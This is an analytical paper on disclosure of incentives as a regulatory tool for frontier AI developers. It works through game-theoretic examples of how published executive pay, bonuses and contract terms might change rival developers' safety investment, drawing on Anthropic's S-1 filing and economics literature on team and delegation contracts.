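# Disclosure of incentives as a regulatory tool for frontier AI developers

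## What a regulator with only disclosure powers can do

Disclosure regulation requires a company to reveal information but leaves it free to decide what to do next. Listed companies, for example, must describe their risks and governance in their annual reports. For frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models, disclosure has mostly meant revealing safety procedures and test results. Disclosure of incentives requires a developer to reveal what it and the people who run it stand to gain or lose from their choices. The hope is that developers will be more willing to spend on safety if they can see what drives their rivals.

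A regulator with only disclosure powers can impose a disclosure duty, which is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority, and can punish developers that ignore it. It cannot set anyone's pay, subsidise safety research or forbid the release of a model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) named three building blocks for regulating frontier models: processes for setting safety standards, reporting requirements that show regulators what developers are doing, and mechanisms to ensure that developers comply with the standards. A disclosure-only regulator has only the reporting requirements. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that developers would comply with standards unless governments intervened, for instance with sanctions or licences.

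In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that governing frontier AI takes standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that developers do follow them. A disclosure duty produces evidence, but it creates incentives only indirectly, when someone reads the disclosure and responds in a way that matters to the developer.

### Incentives, arrangements and conduct

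Incentives here are what a developer or its decision-makers gain or lose by a choice, such as bonuses, equity, revenue targets and penalties. Anthropic disclosed some of these in its S-1, the registration statement that an American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public, which it filed publicly on October 26, 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei received about $17.96 million for 2025, of which only $654,167 was salary. At the end of that year he also held 1,717,000 unvested stock units, worth around $30.3 million, which vest over time and only if the registration for the share sale takes effect. An outsider can therefore tell that he had a personal stake in the listing going ahead. It is harder to tell from the figures whether that stake made him more or less careful, since a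 safety scandal or a late model could spoil a listing.

The same filing covers employees only as a group, not by individual. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding employee options had a paper value of $98.2 billion in June 2026. Working out how much the people who decide on a model's release personally stood to gain would require a finer breakdown.

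Arrangements are the agreements and structures that shape those gains or determine who has the power to decide: investor rights, cloud contracts, board control and auditor fees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the voting power on certain matters and that an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's cloud contracts are another example. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer with bills that large needs steady revenue, so holding back a finished model becomes more expensive. This puts pressure on it to release quickly, even if no one's bonus depends on speed.

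Conduct disclosure covers what a developer does or what happened, such as test results, safety procedures and incidents. Developers now run their strongest models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what they should reveal about this use in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) has a longer list, ranging from training runs and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own system) to near misses. Almost everything on that list is conduct. It omits arrangements such as pay and investor rights, and the closest item is a passing mention of "compute sponsors" in the section on a model's documentation.

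The boundary between arrangements and conduct is somewhat blurred. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish both a governance map showing who controls the company, which would count as an arrangement, and a register of its decisions, which would count as conduct.

Although conduct is what causes harm, a regulator has two reasons to ask about incentives as well. First, disclosures about conduct mostly describe the last model, while a bonus that depends on a launch date can affect decisions about the next one. Second, conduct can be very hard to measure, whereas a vesting schedule is at least written down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that assessing the safety of an AI system may be too difficult even for people who understand its technical details. But incentives are only indirect evidence of behaviour.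 Two executives with identical contracts can make opposite decisions, and a regulator that collected contracts and ignored test results would know little about the danger from any particular model.

### Who reads the information

Six audiences could act on a disclosure. Rival developers could match a safety commitment they had been afraid to make alone. Investors could price the risk or attach conditions to their money. Employees could decide whom to work for, and could contradict a statement they know to be false. Customers could buy elsewhere or write safety terms into their contracts. The regulator could compare developers' filings and refer its findings to a body with stronger powers. The public could press legislators to create such a body.

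Not all of these audiences want the same facts. Strauss, in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, would base disclosure on materiality, meaning whatever about a firm's operations, customers and earnings an investor would care about. Courts and boards already understand this test, but it fits badly where the harm falls on outsiders and never costs the company anything. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) accordingly proposes that AI developers describe the risks their products pose to society, going beyond a listed company's duty to describe risks to itself.

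Employees are an awkward audience for disclosures because they are also a source of information about the developer. Computer Weekly reported an open letter in which AI company staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. A regulator could require developers to disclose such agreements.

### Publication and confidential reporting

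A disclosure duty can send information to everyone or only to an authority, and the difference is decisive for getting rivals to coordinate. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft S-1 to the SEC confidentially on June 1. For nearly five months, the agency's staff could study the company's pay and voting rules while OpenAI and Google had no official access to them. Some of the filing's contents became public in late September, when The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* carried a Reuters account drawn from a copy. Confidential reporting can help a regulator understand an industry, but it cannot change what rivals expect of a developer unless the content, or a believable summary of it, reaches them.

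Much existing and proposed AI reporting goes only to authorities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that this is true of much of the serious-incident data that the EU's AI Act will produce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how the commitments that developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit provide for a public account, with more detail for trusted actors such as home governments. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training runs only to government, but would also share information on risks and safeguards with other developers that contribute reports.

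Developers have respectable reasons for secrecy. Kolt and colleagues list exposed trade secrets, damaged reputations and legal liability, along with a reluctance to take these risks without assurance that competitors will take them too. A disclosure duty that binds every developer addresses the concern about competitors. On trade secrets, *Who Can Say No?* argues that laboratories give away less if they publish governance information instead of capability information. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) finds a precedent in drug companies, which reveal trial methods and development timelines to investors while protecting their formulas. The analogy is helpful only up to a point, because a rival could use disclosed pay terms to poach staff.

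A regulator could read every developer's bonus contracts in confidence and publish only its finding, for example that none of them rewards an early launch. This would change developers' plans only if they trusted the regulator's reading and each knew that the others had heard the same announcement. Askell and colleagues stress the second condition, writing that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical to getting cooperation started.

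The timing of disclosure matters as much as its audience. Prior disclosure happens before the other parties choose their actions. A developer that learns of a rival's incentives after committing its computing power and announcing its release date has learned of them too late to inform those decisions. Anthropic's S-1 appeared when it did because the company wanted to sell shares, and the schedule of a share sale has no particular connection with when other developers set their safety budgets. A regulator that wanted prior disclosure would have to set the date itself.

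### Why developers may invest too little in safety

Safety investment here means the money, computing power, staff time or delay that a developer spends to reduce the risk from its models. Delay may be the most expensive of these. Askell and colleagues set out the basic argument. The developer pays for testing and research, and each month of delay also weakens its market position if being first brings patents, scarce talent and customers who find it hard to switch. But much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product and do not pay the developer for the accidents it prevents.

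Recent economic models add detail to both halves of this. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a model provider that sells access to competing firms. The provider chooses its safety spending before bargaining over fees, and it may spend too little because the fees give it only part of the value its spending creates. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies the catastrophic case, in which a disaster at any one laboratory wipes out every laboratory's stake, but each laboratory weighs only its own loss. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds for the group but gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning the market.

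Askell and colleagues observe that even a developer's own losses are limited to what it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes. Anthropic has told investors something similar. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company said damages from such an incident could be so large that it could not obtain insurance against them.

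None of this proves that developers underinvest, or by how much. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers, in which case rushing gains little, and they think it implausible that companies care only about profit. They also ask why drug makers, who gain a great deal from reaching the market early, have not competed by cutting testing until it was worthless. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. A regulator with only disclosure powers cannot apply that kind of pressure directly, so it has to consider how developers respond to one another.

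### The assurance game and the dilemma

Suppose two developers each decide whether to invest properly in safety or to hold back and move faster. In an assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt, each prefers to invest if the other does and to hold back if the other does not. They can settle into both investing or both holding back, and they stay in the second, worse outcome because each doubts that the other will invest. In a dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer gains by holding back whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both invested. Removing doubt would not solve this, because a developer certain that its rival would invest would still gain by holding back.

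The general literature often fails to distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from the Stag Hunt. Askell and colleagues use a definition of "collective action problem" that covers both games. They deliberately loosened the philosopher Jon Elster's definition, in which each party gains by defecting "regardless of what others do", by replacing that phrase with "given what we expect others will do". Treating the games alike does little harm when a government can use fines and subsidies because, as they note, any change that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt. But a change that solves the Stag Hunt may not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a regulator that can only inform is limited to remedies that may work only for the Stag Hunt.

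Disclosure can also do harm in an assurance game. Askell and colleagues argue that both trust and distrust between companies tend to reinforce themselves. If a disclosure reveals that a rival's executives earn most by shipping first, a developer that was unsure whether to invest in safety now has good reason not to.

Disclosure has some chance of helping even when developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Askell and colleagues point out that when developers interact repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can make the situation resemble a Stag Hunt. Publication might also change the incentives themselves if investors or staff object to what they read, or if a developer rewrites a contract because outsiders will see it.

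Anthropic's filing gives some support to both answers about which game frontier developers are playing. On thezvi's reading, the company will join in pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability development so that safety work can catch up, only if the whole industry does. That fits an assurance game. On the same reading, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which fits better with a player that dares not slow down at all. In theory, the answer may depend on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that share a risk of disaster. They find that either racing or pacing can sustain itself when the risk is middling, but only racing can when it is low and only pacing when it is high. If that is roughly right, learning about a rival's incentives would matter most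 in the middle range, where expectations decide the outcome.

Whether a disclosure-only regulator can raise safety investment therefore depends on whether revealing incentives and arrangements before the other developers choose changes what those developers expect of each other or stand to gain. Few studies have tested this on AI developers. Most of the evidence concerns disclosure of conduct, or comes from industries with many more firms and a long record of accidents to learn from.

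## How disclosed incentives can coordinate safety investment

A developer that can see what its rival gains by investing in safety can often predict whether the rival will invest. In an assurance game, that prediction can determine whether the developer invests too. A hypothetical numerical example shows how this works and when disclosure fails or backfires.

### Two developers and an accident

Two developers decide at the same time whether to invest in safety. Investing costs 4. An accident happens unless both invest, and avoiding it is worth 10 to each. If both invest, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. A developer that invests alone loses 4, and one that does not invest gets 0 whatever its rival does.

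With probability q, a developer has a contract that pays it 5 for investing, so it gains 1 on net even if it invests alone. A developer with this contract is called committed, and one without it is called ordinary. The payment could be a bonus tied to safety work, or it could come from customers, like the firms in Tsoy's analysis that will pay higher access fees for a safer model. Each developer knows its own contract and the value of q, and the two developers' contracts are independent.

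Suppose first that developers cannot see each other's contracts, and that each is committed to investing with probability q = 0.3. A pessimistic ordinary developer expects any ordinary rival to hold back, so it expects only a committed rival to invest alongside it. Its expected benefit from investing is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than the cost of 4, so it holds back. Both developers therefore invest only if both are committed, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

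Under prior disclosure, an ordinary developer that sees a committed rival knows the accident is avoidable, so it invests and gains 6. Two ordinary developers can still fail to invest, since each sees that the other has no special reason to do so. The probability that both are ordinary is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both developers invest in the remaining cases, so the probability that both invest rises from 0.09 to 0.51.

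Disclosure does harm at q = 0.5. Under secrecy, an ordinary developer now expects a payoff of 5 from investing and 4 from holding back, even if it expects every ordinary rival to hold back, so everyone invests. Under disclosure, two ordinary developers would recognise each other and hold back. Both developers are ordinary a quarter of the time, so the probability that both invest drops from 1 to 0.75.

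The switch happens at q = 0.4, where 10q = 4. In general, the threshold is the cost of investing divided by the benefit of avoiding the accident.

| Chance that a developer is committed (q) | Both invest under secrecy | Both invest under prior disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Below the threshold, disclosure helps when exactly one of the two developers is committed, which happens 42% of the time at q = 0.3. If investors gave every developer the same terms, such mixed pairs would never arise and disclosure would not help. Above the threshold, disclosure does harm when both developers are ordinary, so the harm is greatest just past q = 0.4 and shrinks as committed developers become more common.

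### Partial coverage and more developers

A disclosure law may reach only one of the two developers, for instance because the other is based abroad. In the example, one-sided disclosure never does worse than secrecy. At q = 0.3, both developers invest whenever the one under the duty is committed, so the probability that both invest is 0.3. At q = 0.5, both always invest. An ordinary developer under the duty still cannot see its rival's contract, and this uncertainty leads it to invest, because it expects 5 from investing and 4 from not investing. The rival can work this out and invests too.

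Adding developers makes the problem harder. Suppose there are three, and the accident happens unless all of them invest. One committed developer is no longer enough, because the two ordinary ones still have to trust each other. At q = 0.3, disclosure raises the chance that all three invest from about 0.03 to 0.22. With five developers, the chance is only about 0.03 even with disclosure. But with three developers, secrecy leaves the ordinary ones holding back until q reaches about 0.63, so disclosure now helps at q = 0.5, raising the chance that all invest from 0.125 to 0.5. As the number of developers whose safety work is indispensable grows, disclosure helps over a wider range of q but succeeds less often.

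### Why plan for the pessimistic equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer would want to depart from alone. When two ordinary developers can see each other's contracts, there are two obvious equilibria, one where both invest and one where both hold back. The results so far pessimistically assume the one with the least investment. If developers instead expected the better equilibrium, everyone would invest at any value of q, with or without disclosure, so a disclosure duty would be pointless.

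Economists who study this kind of contract usually plan for the bad outcome. Halac (2025), in *Contracting for Coordination*, surveys work in which the principal, who designs the contracts, seeks the best payoff she can guarantee across all equilibria. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004), looks for rewards under which everyone invests in every equilibrium. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, have the same goal, and note that in their setting this means planning for the equilibrium with the lowest effort.

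A regulator worried about catastrophe has good reason to be this cautious. But pessimism is a strong assumption about how developers think, and the case for disclosure is sensitive to it. At q = 0.3, an ordinary developer under secrecy will invest if it thinks an ordinary rival has more than a one-in-seven chance of investing. If disclosure reveals that the rival is ordinary, the developer will invest only if it thinks that chance is more than two in five. Developers whose estimates fall between those figures would invest under secrecy but might not after disclosure. Experiments are needed to establish what people expect in practice.

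### When holding back pays

The game changes if a developer gains 8 by holding back while its rival invests, perhaps because it ships earlier and takes the rival's customers. By holding back, an ordinary developer then gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival invests, and 0 instead of −4 if the rival also holds back. Holding back is therefore better whatever the rival does, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

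Committed developers still invest, since under the contract investing gives them 11 rather than 8 if their rival invests, and 1 rather than 0 if it doesn't. But an ordinary developer that learns its rival is committed learns only that it can get 8 without investing. Both developers invest with probability 0.09 at q = 0.3 and 0.25 at q = 0.5, with or without disclosure.

A smaller temptation has the opposite effect. If holding back against an investing rival pays 5, an ordinary developer that is sure its rival will invest still prefers to invest, because investing pays 6. Under secrecy, it expects 10q − 4 from investing and 5q from holding back, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8. At q = 0.5, secrecy gives 0.25 and disclosure gives 0.75, the reverse of the original ranking. Competitive pressure thus strengthens the case for disclosure until holding back against an investing rival pays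 more than 6, after which disclosure has no effect.

A regulator would find that point hard to locate, because it would need to know about both safety bonuses and whatever makes a head start valuable, such as revenue targets or exclusive contracts with large customers. A disclosure duty limited to safety-related pay would not reveal the value of a head start, which also helps determine which game the developers are in.

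### Disclosure after the choice

Suppose the regulator publishes the contracts the day after both developers have fixed their safety budgets. With the original payoffs and q = 0.3, an ordinary developer still compares 3 with 4 and holds back, so the probability that both invest stays at 0.09. Knowing that the contracts will be published doesn't help, because the developer must decide before it learns which contract its rival has. In 42% of cases, an ordinary developer would later learn that its rival was committed and that they could have avoided the accident if both had invested.

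Late disclosure can inform the next decision, as long as the same contracts are still in force. A multi-year equity grant may well last until then, but a bonus for a single launch will not.

Seeing what a rival does would be better than seeing its contract. If one developer chooses first and the other watches, both invest at every value of q in the original example, because the follower gains 6 by matching a rival that invests and the leader can count on that. Winter's 2024 lecture slides give a related result, that a principal can motivate a team more cheaply when its members act in sequence. Halac and colleagues explain that a principal often has to work through incentives anyway, because effort is hard to observe and people working in parallel cannot wait to see what the others have done. Both difficulties apply to developers that train competing models at the same time. Acting in sequence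 would also not help them in the dilemma, because an ordinary follower would take the 8.

### Private contracts in teams

The economics of teams deals with a similar problem, in which several people work on a joint project and each one's effort is worth more if the others work too. Buffa, Liu and White (2022), in *Providing Incentives with Private Contracts*, study a principal who hires two such agents, pays them bonuses if the project succeeds, and keeps the rest. Each agent would work harder if he knew the other had a generous bonus, so she would like to promise each that the other has one. But when the contracts are private, she can persuade one agent to work hard and then save money by quietly offering the other less. Both agents foresee this and discount what she tells them.

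Buffa and colleagues prove that both agents are paid less and work less under private contracts than under public ones. The size of the loss depends on how strongly effort affects success. Solving their model for two equally skilled agents, with skill set at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, gives bonuses worth 50% of the project's value under public contracts and 40% under private ones. Private contracts also lower the chance of success from 12.5% to 10%.

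Unlike the two-developer example, this result does not rely on pessimism about which equilibrium occurs. Buffa and colleagues acknowledge another equilibrium in which nobody works, but they set it aside because everyone would prefer the one they study. In their model, privacy is harmful because it makes the principal's promises worthless. In the two-developer example, the contracts are fixed from the start, so disclosure can only reveal them. If someone can rewrite the contracts, outside scrutiny may also change their terms.

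Buffa and colleagues also find a partial remedy. The principal can put one agent in charge of the other's contract, so that at least one of them sees both. Total pay then always rises, although the agent in charge keeps at least half of it. The remedy works because someone whose own effort depends on the contract can see it. For AI developers, this suggests that disclosure could work even if they shared it only with each other.

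A major limitation of the comparison is that rival developers have no common principal who hires them, sets their bonuses and profits from their joint success. An investor with stakes in several developers comes closest, and might well want to promise each of them that the others are also being careful.

A developer may disclose a bonus and then not pay it. The committed developer's contract is enforceable, but many executive bonuses depend on a board's judgement. Fahn and Zanarone (2021), in *Pay Transparency Under Subjective Performance Evaluation*, model bonuses that an employer can refuse to pay after seeing the work. Transparency makes the promise more credible, because an employee who sees a colleague cheated will leave too. But it also causes envy, which the employer must compensate employees for, and leads the employer to rely more on fixed salary and less on bonuses. A rival should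 therefore treat a discretionary safety bonus as weaker evidence than a contractual one.

### How uncertainty can help

In Winter's model, each member of a team handles one task, and the project succeeds only if every task does. A member who invests is sure to complete the task, but one who doesn't may still complete it by chance. The principal sees only whether the whole project succeeded, and all rewards are public.

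Winter proves that the cheapest rewards that guarantee investment are unequal, even if the members are identical. The principal pays one member enough to invest whatever the others do. The next member can see this and so needs less, and so on. Winter's slides give an example with three members whose costs are almost exactly 1 and whose tasks succeed half the time if neglected. The rewards are about 8, 4 and 2, or 14 in total. Paying everyone slightly more than 2 would cost only about 6, but then there would be two equilibria, one in which all three invest and one in which none do. To rule out the second outcome with equal rewards, the principal would have to pay everyone about 8. Every member's reward must be different if and only if returns are increasing, meaning that each further member who invests adds more to the chance of success than the one before.

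The committed developer resembles the member who receives 8. Its incentive is strong enough that it would invest even if the others did not, and the others invest because they can see that incentive. Public contracts make this possible, but Winter does not show that they are better than private ones, since he considers only public rewards.

Halac and colleagues drop that restriction and find that the principal can do better by keeping contracts private. Take two workers whose effort costs 1 and whose neglected tasks again succeed half the time. A worker needs a bonus of 4 if he is sure his colleague will shirk and 2 if he is sure his colleague will work, so Winter's public scheme costs 6. Suppose instead that the principal tosses a coin to decide whether the first worker gets 4 or 2, and doesn't tell the second worker the result. The second worker knows there is at least an even chance that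 the first will work regardless of what he does himself, so a bonus of 2.67 is enough to persuade him to work. Since the second worker is sure to work, the first will too, even for a bonus of 2. The average cost falls to 5.67.

The saving arises because an even chance that a colleague is working hard lowers the bonus a pessimistic worker needs by more than half as much as certainty would. Giving both workers some assurance therefore costs less than giving one of them full assurance. Halac and colleagues extend the idea until neither worker can tell whether he is leading or following. The total cost then approaches 5.33, and both workers almost always receive the same bonus of 2.67.

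The same effect explains why secrecy does better than disclosure in the two-developer example at q = 0.5, where ordinary developers invest because their rival might be committed. But the theorem itself concerns the principal's costs. Everyone works under both the public and the private scheme, and secrecy only reduces what the principal pays. The theorem also assumes that the principal designs the uncertainty and commits to it, and that the workers know the odds. Nobody arranges AI developers' contracts in this way. And if workers can show each other verified contracts before they act, Halac and colleagues find an equilibrium in which everyone does so, because the other workers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, and this removes the advantage of secrecy.

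Later work on public contracts has mixed results. In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan lets team members choose between two public messages that determine their bonuses, and finds that the principal no longer has to pay them extra to offset their doubts about each other. This result holds only if members can rule out inferior strategies over several rounds of reasoning. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, studies a situation closer to that of an AI developer, in which a principal can contract with her own agent but not with an outsider whose choice also matters. If the agent and the outsider depend on each other in the same way, public contracting can leave the principal worse off than private contracting.

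*Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the principal reveals facts about the project, such as how difficult it is, instead of facts about pay. When team members can substitute for one another, full transparency always gives her at least three quarters of the best achievable profit. When their efforts are complementary, it can reduce a positive profit to zero, even though the model assumes that the agents play the equilibrium she prefers. Safety work is complementary among developers who can all cause the same accident, so this second result is a concern for disclosure. In the two-agent case that proves it, however, the principal can still get both agents to work under full transparency, but only by giving them everything the project earns. A regulator that cares about safety investment and not about anyone's profit could accept that.

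A regulator can sometimes encourage more safety investment by publishing less detail. Suppose the share of committed developers, q, is 0.5, but developers believe it is 0.3. If contracts stay secret, ordinary developers hold back, and both developers invest with probability 0.25. Publishing each developer's contract raises this probability to 0.75. Publishing only the true share of committed developers, without identifying them, raises it to 1, because every ordinary developer then expects a payoff of 5 from investing and 4 from holding back.

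If the true share is 0.3, the regulator has to reveal something about individual contracts, but it can do better than full disclosure. It could read the contracts in confidence and announce "go ahead" whenever at least one developer is committed, and also in 64% of the cases where neither is. An ordinary developer that hears the announcement puts the chance of a committed rival just above 0.4 and invests. Both developers then invest with probability 0.82, compared with 0.51 under full disclosure. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information*, give a general method for designing contracts together with what each agent learns about the others. But a public authority would struggle to use such a rule, because it would have to admit in advance that it sometimes says "go ahead" when neither developer is committed, and still persuade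 both to act on the announcement.

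## How developers may change their incentives once others can see them

The two-developer example assumed fixed contracts, but a board that knows its rivals will read a bonus plan may write a different plan.

### Writing contracts for rivals to read

Strategic delegation means choosing a manager's pay partly for its effect on competitors. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, model it in two stages. First, the owners of two firms each choose how much to reward their manager for profit and for sales revenue. The managers then learn each other's contracts and decide how much to produce. Although the owners care only about profit, in equilibrium they also reward sales.

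Suppose two firms share a market where the price is 70 minus total output, and each unit costs 25 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 15 units, the price is 40 and each firm earns 225. Suppose one owner instead gives her manager a contract that puts a 45% weight on sales revenue and 55% on profit. Her manager acts as if a unit cost only 13.75, because costs count only in the profit part, and produces 22.5 units. The rival manager sees the contract, expects the extra output and cuts his own to 11.25. The first firm now earns about 253 and its rival about 127.

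But the rival's owner can do the same. In equilibrium, each owner puts a weight of 36% on sales, each firm produces 18 units, and the price falls to 34. Each firm earns 162, so both owners would have done better if neither had tried it, although customers benefit.

Fershtman and Judd find the reverse when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price. Owners penalise sales to give their managers a reason to keep prices high, which encourages rivals to charge more too, and both firms earn more. Visible contracts therefore increase competition if rivals back off when a firm competes aggressively, and reduce it if rivals also hold back when a firm competes less aggressively.

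Strategic pay should matter most in industries with a few competing firms, such as frontier AI. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion fades toward zero as the number of firms grows. Owners can also get the same effect by hiring someone with a reputation for aggression, which a pay filing would not show.

The managers in this model know each other's contracts. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that a contract outsiders cannot see cannot commit a manager if everyone knows both that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating him and that he and the owner have the same preferences over income and effort. But those conditions typically fail, and then terms written only to motivate the manager or share risk with him may also commit him against rivals. Secret pay may therefore still have some strategic effect, so a disclosure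 duty may change less than a simple comparison of public and private contracts suggests.

### A growth bonus and a safety bonus

A hypothetical case shows how this could affect safety. The chief executives of developers A and B each decide whether to rush out a model or test it carefully. A's board offers its chief executive a bonus worth 3, either for growth, which requires rushing, or for safety, which requires careful testing. Apart from the bonus, each executive cares only about their own company's payoff. A's board lowers the fixed salary to offset the bonus, so the company pays no more overall. B's chief executive sees A's contract before deciding.

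In a head-start market, each developer wants to do the opposite of its rival. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one rushes, it gets 7 and the careful one gets 2. If both rush, they spend so much competing for the same customers that each gets 0. In a shared-risk market, an accident at either developer hurts both. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to match its rival. Each gets 6 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0.

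In every case the bonus is large enough to settle what A does, so B only has to choose its best response.

| A's published bonus | Head-start market | Shared-risk market |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | B is careful: A gets 7, B gets 2 | B rushes: each gets 2 |
| Safety | B rushes: A gets 2, B gets 7 | B is careful: each gets 6 |

In the head-start market, a growth bonus deters B and a safety bonus emboldens it. The effects reverse in the shared-risk market, where a growth bonus provokes B and a safety bonus reassures it. The deterrence in the head-start market resembles the entry game in Kockesen's lecture slides, where a contract that removes an incumbent's gain from accommodating a newcomer keeps the newcomer out.

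Disclosure gives boards reasons to rewrite their contracts. In the head-start market, a board that had been paying an undisclosed safety bonus would want to drop it before publication, because B would respond by rushing. If both boards published growth bonuses instead, both developers would rush and get nothing. In the shared-risk market, a board might add a safety bonus just so that B could see it. A board might do the same in the earlier coordination example, where an ordinary developer facing another ordinary one could gain 6 instead of 0 by adopting the committed developer's contract. If boards did this, disclosure could do more good than the calculations with fixed contracts suggest.

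### When an inspector reads the contracts

Regulators, auditors and journalists read pay contracts too, and use them to decide whom to investigate. Corona and Kim (2019), in *The Contract Disclosure Mandate and Earnings Management under External Scrutiny*, model a law that makes firms disclose their managers' contracts to such an inspector. The draft of November 30, 2019 sets out the following sequence for a group of identical firms:

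1. Each owner signs a contract that gives her manager a fixed salary plus a share of the earnings he reports. A contract with a larger share is steeper.
2. Each manager decides how hard to work, which affects the firm's true earnings.
3. He privately learns the true earnings and issues a report, which he can inflate.
4. The owner pays him according to the report.
5. The inspector decides how closely to examine each firm, and penalises both owner and manager in proportion to the inflation it detects.

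A manager inflates reported earnings more if his pay depends more heavily on them, and less if he expects close scrutiny or if the firm's internal controls are strong. He inflates them by (β − d × s) / k, where β is his share of reported earnings, d is the rate at which the inspector penalises him, s is the level of scrutiny and k is the strength of the controls.

When contracts are public, the inspector examines firms with steeper contracts more closely because it expects more inflation there. An owner therefore has a first-mover advantage, since her choice of contract affects how closely the inspector examines her firm. When contracts are private, the inspector still guesses them correctly in equilibrium, but an owner cannot change its guess by changing her contract.

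Disclosure also creates spillovers between firms. If the inspector has limited resources, a steeper contract at one firm draws scrutiny away from the others, whose managers then inflate more. If the inspector instead learns from each case, for example by discovering a trick that other firms also use, a steeper contract at one firm brings more scrutiny to all of them. Neither owner nor manager considers these effects on other firms.

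Disclosure can make a manager's contract steeper or flatter, depending on how scrutiny affects the owner's costs. Closer scrutiny discourages the manager from inflating, which saves the owner money, but it also raises the owner's own penalty for whatever inflation remains. The saving is larger if penalties fall mainly on managers or if internal controls are weak. Corona and Kim find that disclosure then makes contracts steeper, and effort, inflation and scrutiny rise in proportion. Otherwise, contracts become flatter, and effort, inflation and scrutiny fall.

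Suppose the model has four firms, the spillover is half the inspector's direct cost of scrutiny, and the other parameters, including the combined penalty rate, equal 1. If managers bear 80% of the penalties, disclosure raises both the managers' share of reported earnings and the amount of inflation by about 4%. If owners bear 80%, disclosure lowers both by about 13%.

Owners gain from disclosure if there is only one firm, if there are very many, or if there is no spillover, meaning that scrutinising one firm does not affect the cost of scrutinising another. With a few firms, they also gain if the spillover is at most half the direct cost. Above that level, a large enough spillover can make private contracts better for owners, because each one's attempt to steer the inspector harms the others. In the numerical version where owners bear 80% of the penalties, raising the spillover to 0.9 makes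 private contracts about 3% more profitable when there are two firms. With four firms, public contracts are still slightly better.

Disclosure raises social welfare if and only if closer scrutiny lowers an owner's costs, which is also the condition under which it increases the inflation of reports. Welfare can rise along with inflation because Corona and Kim measure welfare as the combined payoff of the owners and the inspector. In this measure, penalties only transfer money, while steeper contracts encourage valuable effort. The measure leaves out harm to outsiders who rely on an inflated report.

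*Contract Disclosure under External Scrutiny* (Corona and Kim, 2024), the version published in *The Accounting Review*, states the condition in its abstract in terms of weak internal controls instead of relative penalties. The abstract still reports that disclosure can increase both manipulation and welfare, and that it improves firm value only if the monitor's resources are not strongly constrained.

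These effects all arise because the inspector decides where to look after reading the contracts. Corona and Kim note that if the inspector could commit in advance to a level of scrutiny, public and private contracts would lead to the same outcome.

### Private renegotiation

A published contract commits no one if the board and the manager can quietly replace it. In the head-start market, A's growth bonus deters B only if B believes that A will rush whatever B does. But once A's board learned that B was rushing too, it would prefer careful testing, which yields 2 instead of 0, and would want to cancel the bonus. If B expects this, it ignores the bonus and rushes.

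The safety bonus in the shared-risk market is more stable. As long as A's board expects B to be careful, it has no reason to cancel the bonus, because being careful yields 6 and rushing yields 4. But if the board starts to doubt B, it will want to cancel the bonus before B rushes. B then has to consider whether A's board still trusts it, even though publication was supposed to remove that doubt.

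Corona and Kim assume that, in their public regime, firms must disclose contracts and someone verifies that they fulfil them. In the private regime, an owner may disclose her contract voluntarily, but this changes nothing because she can renegotiate it in private afterwards. An announcement of a safety bonus is therefore not a public contract in their sense.

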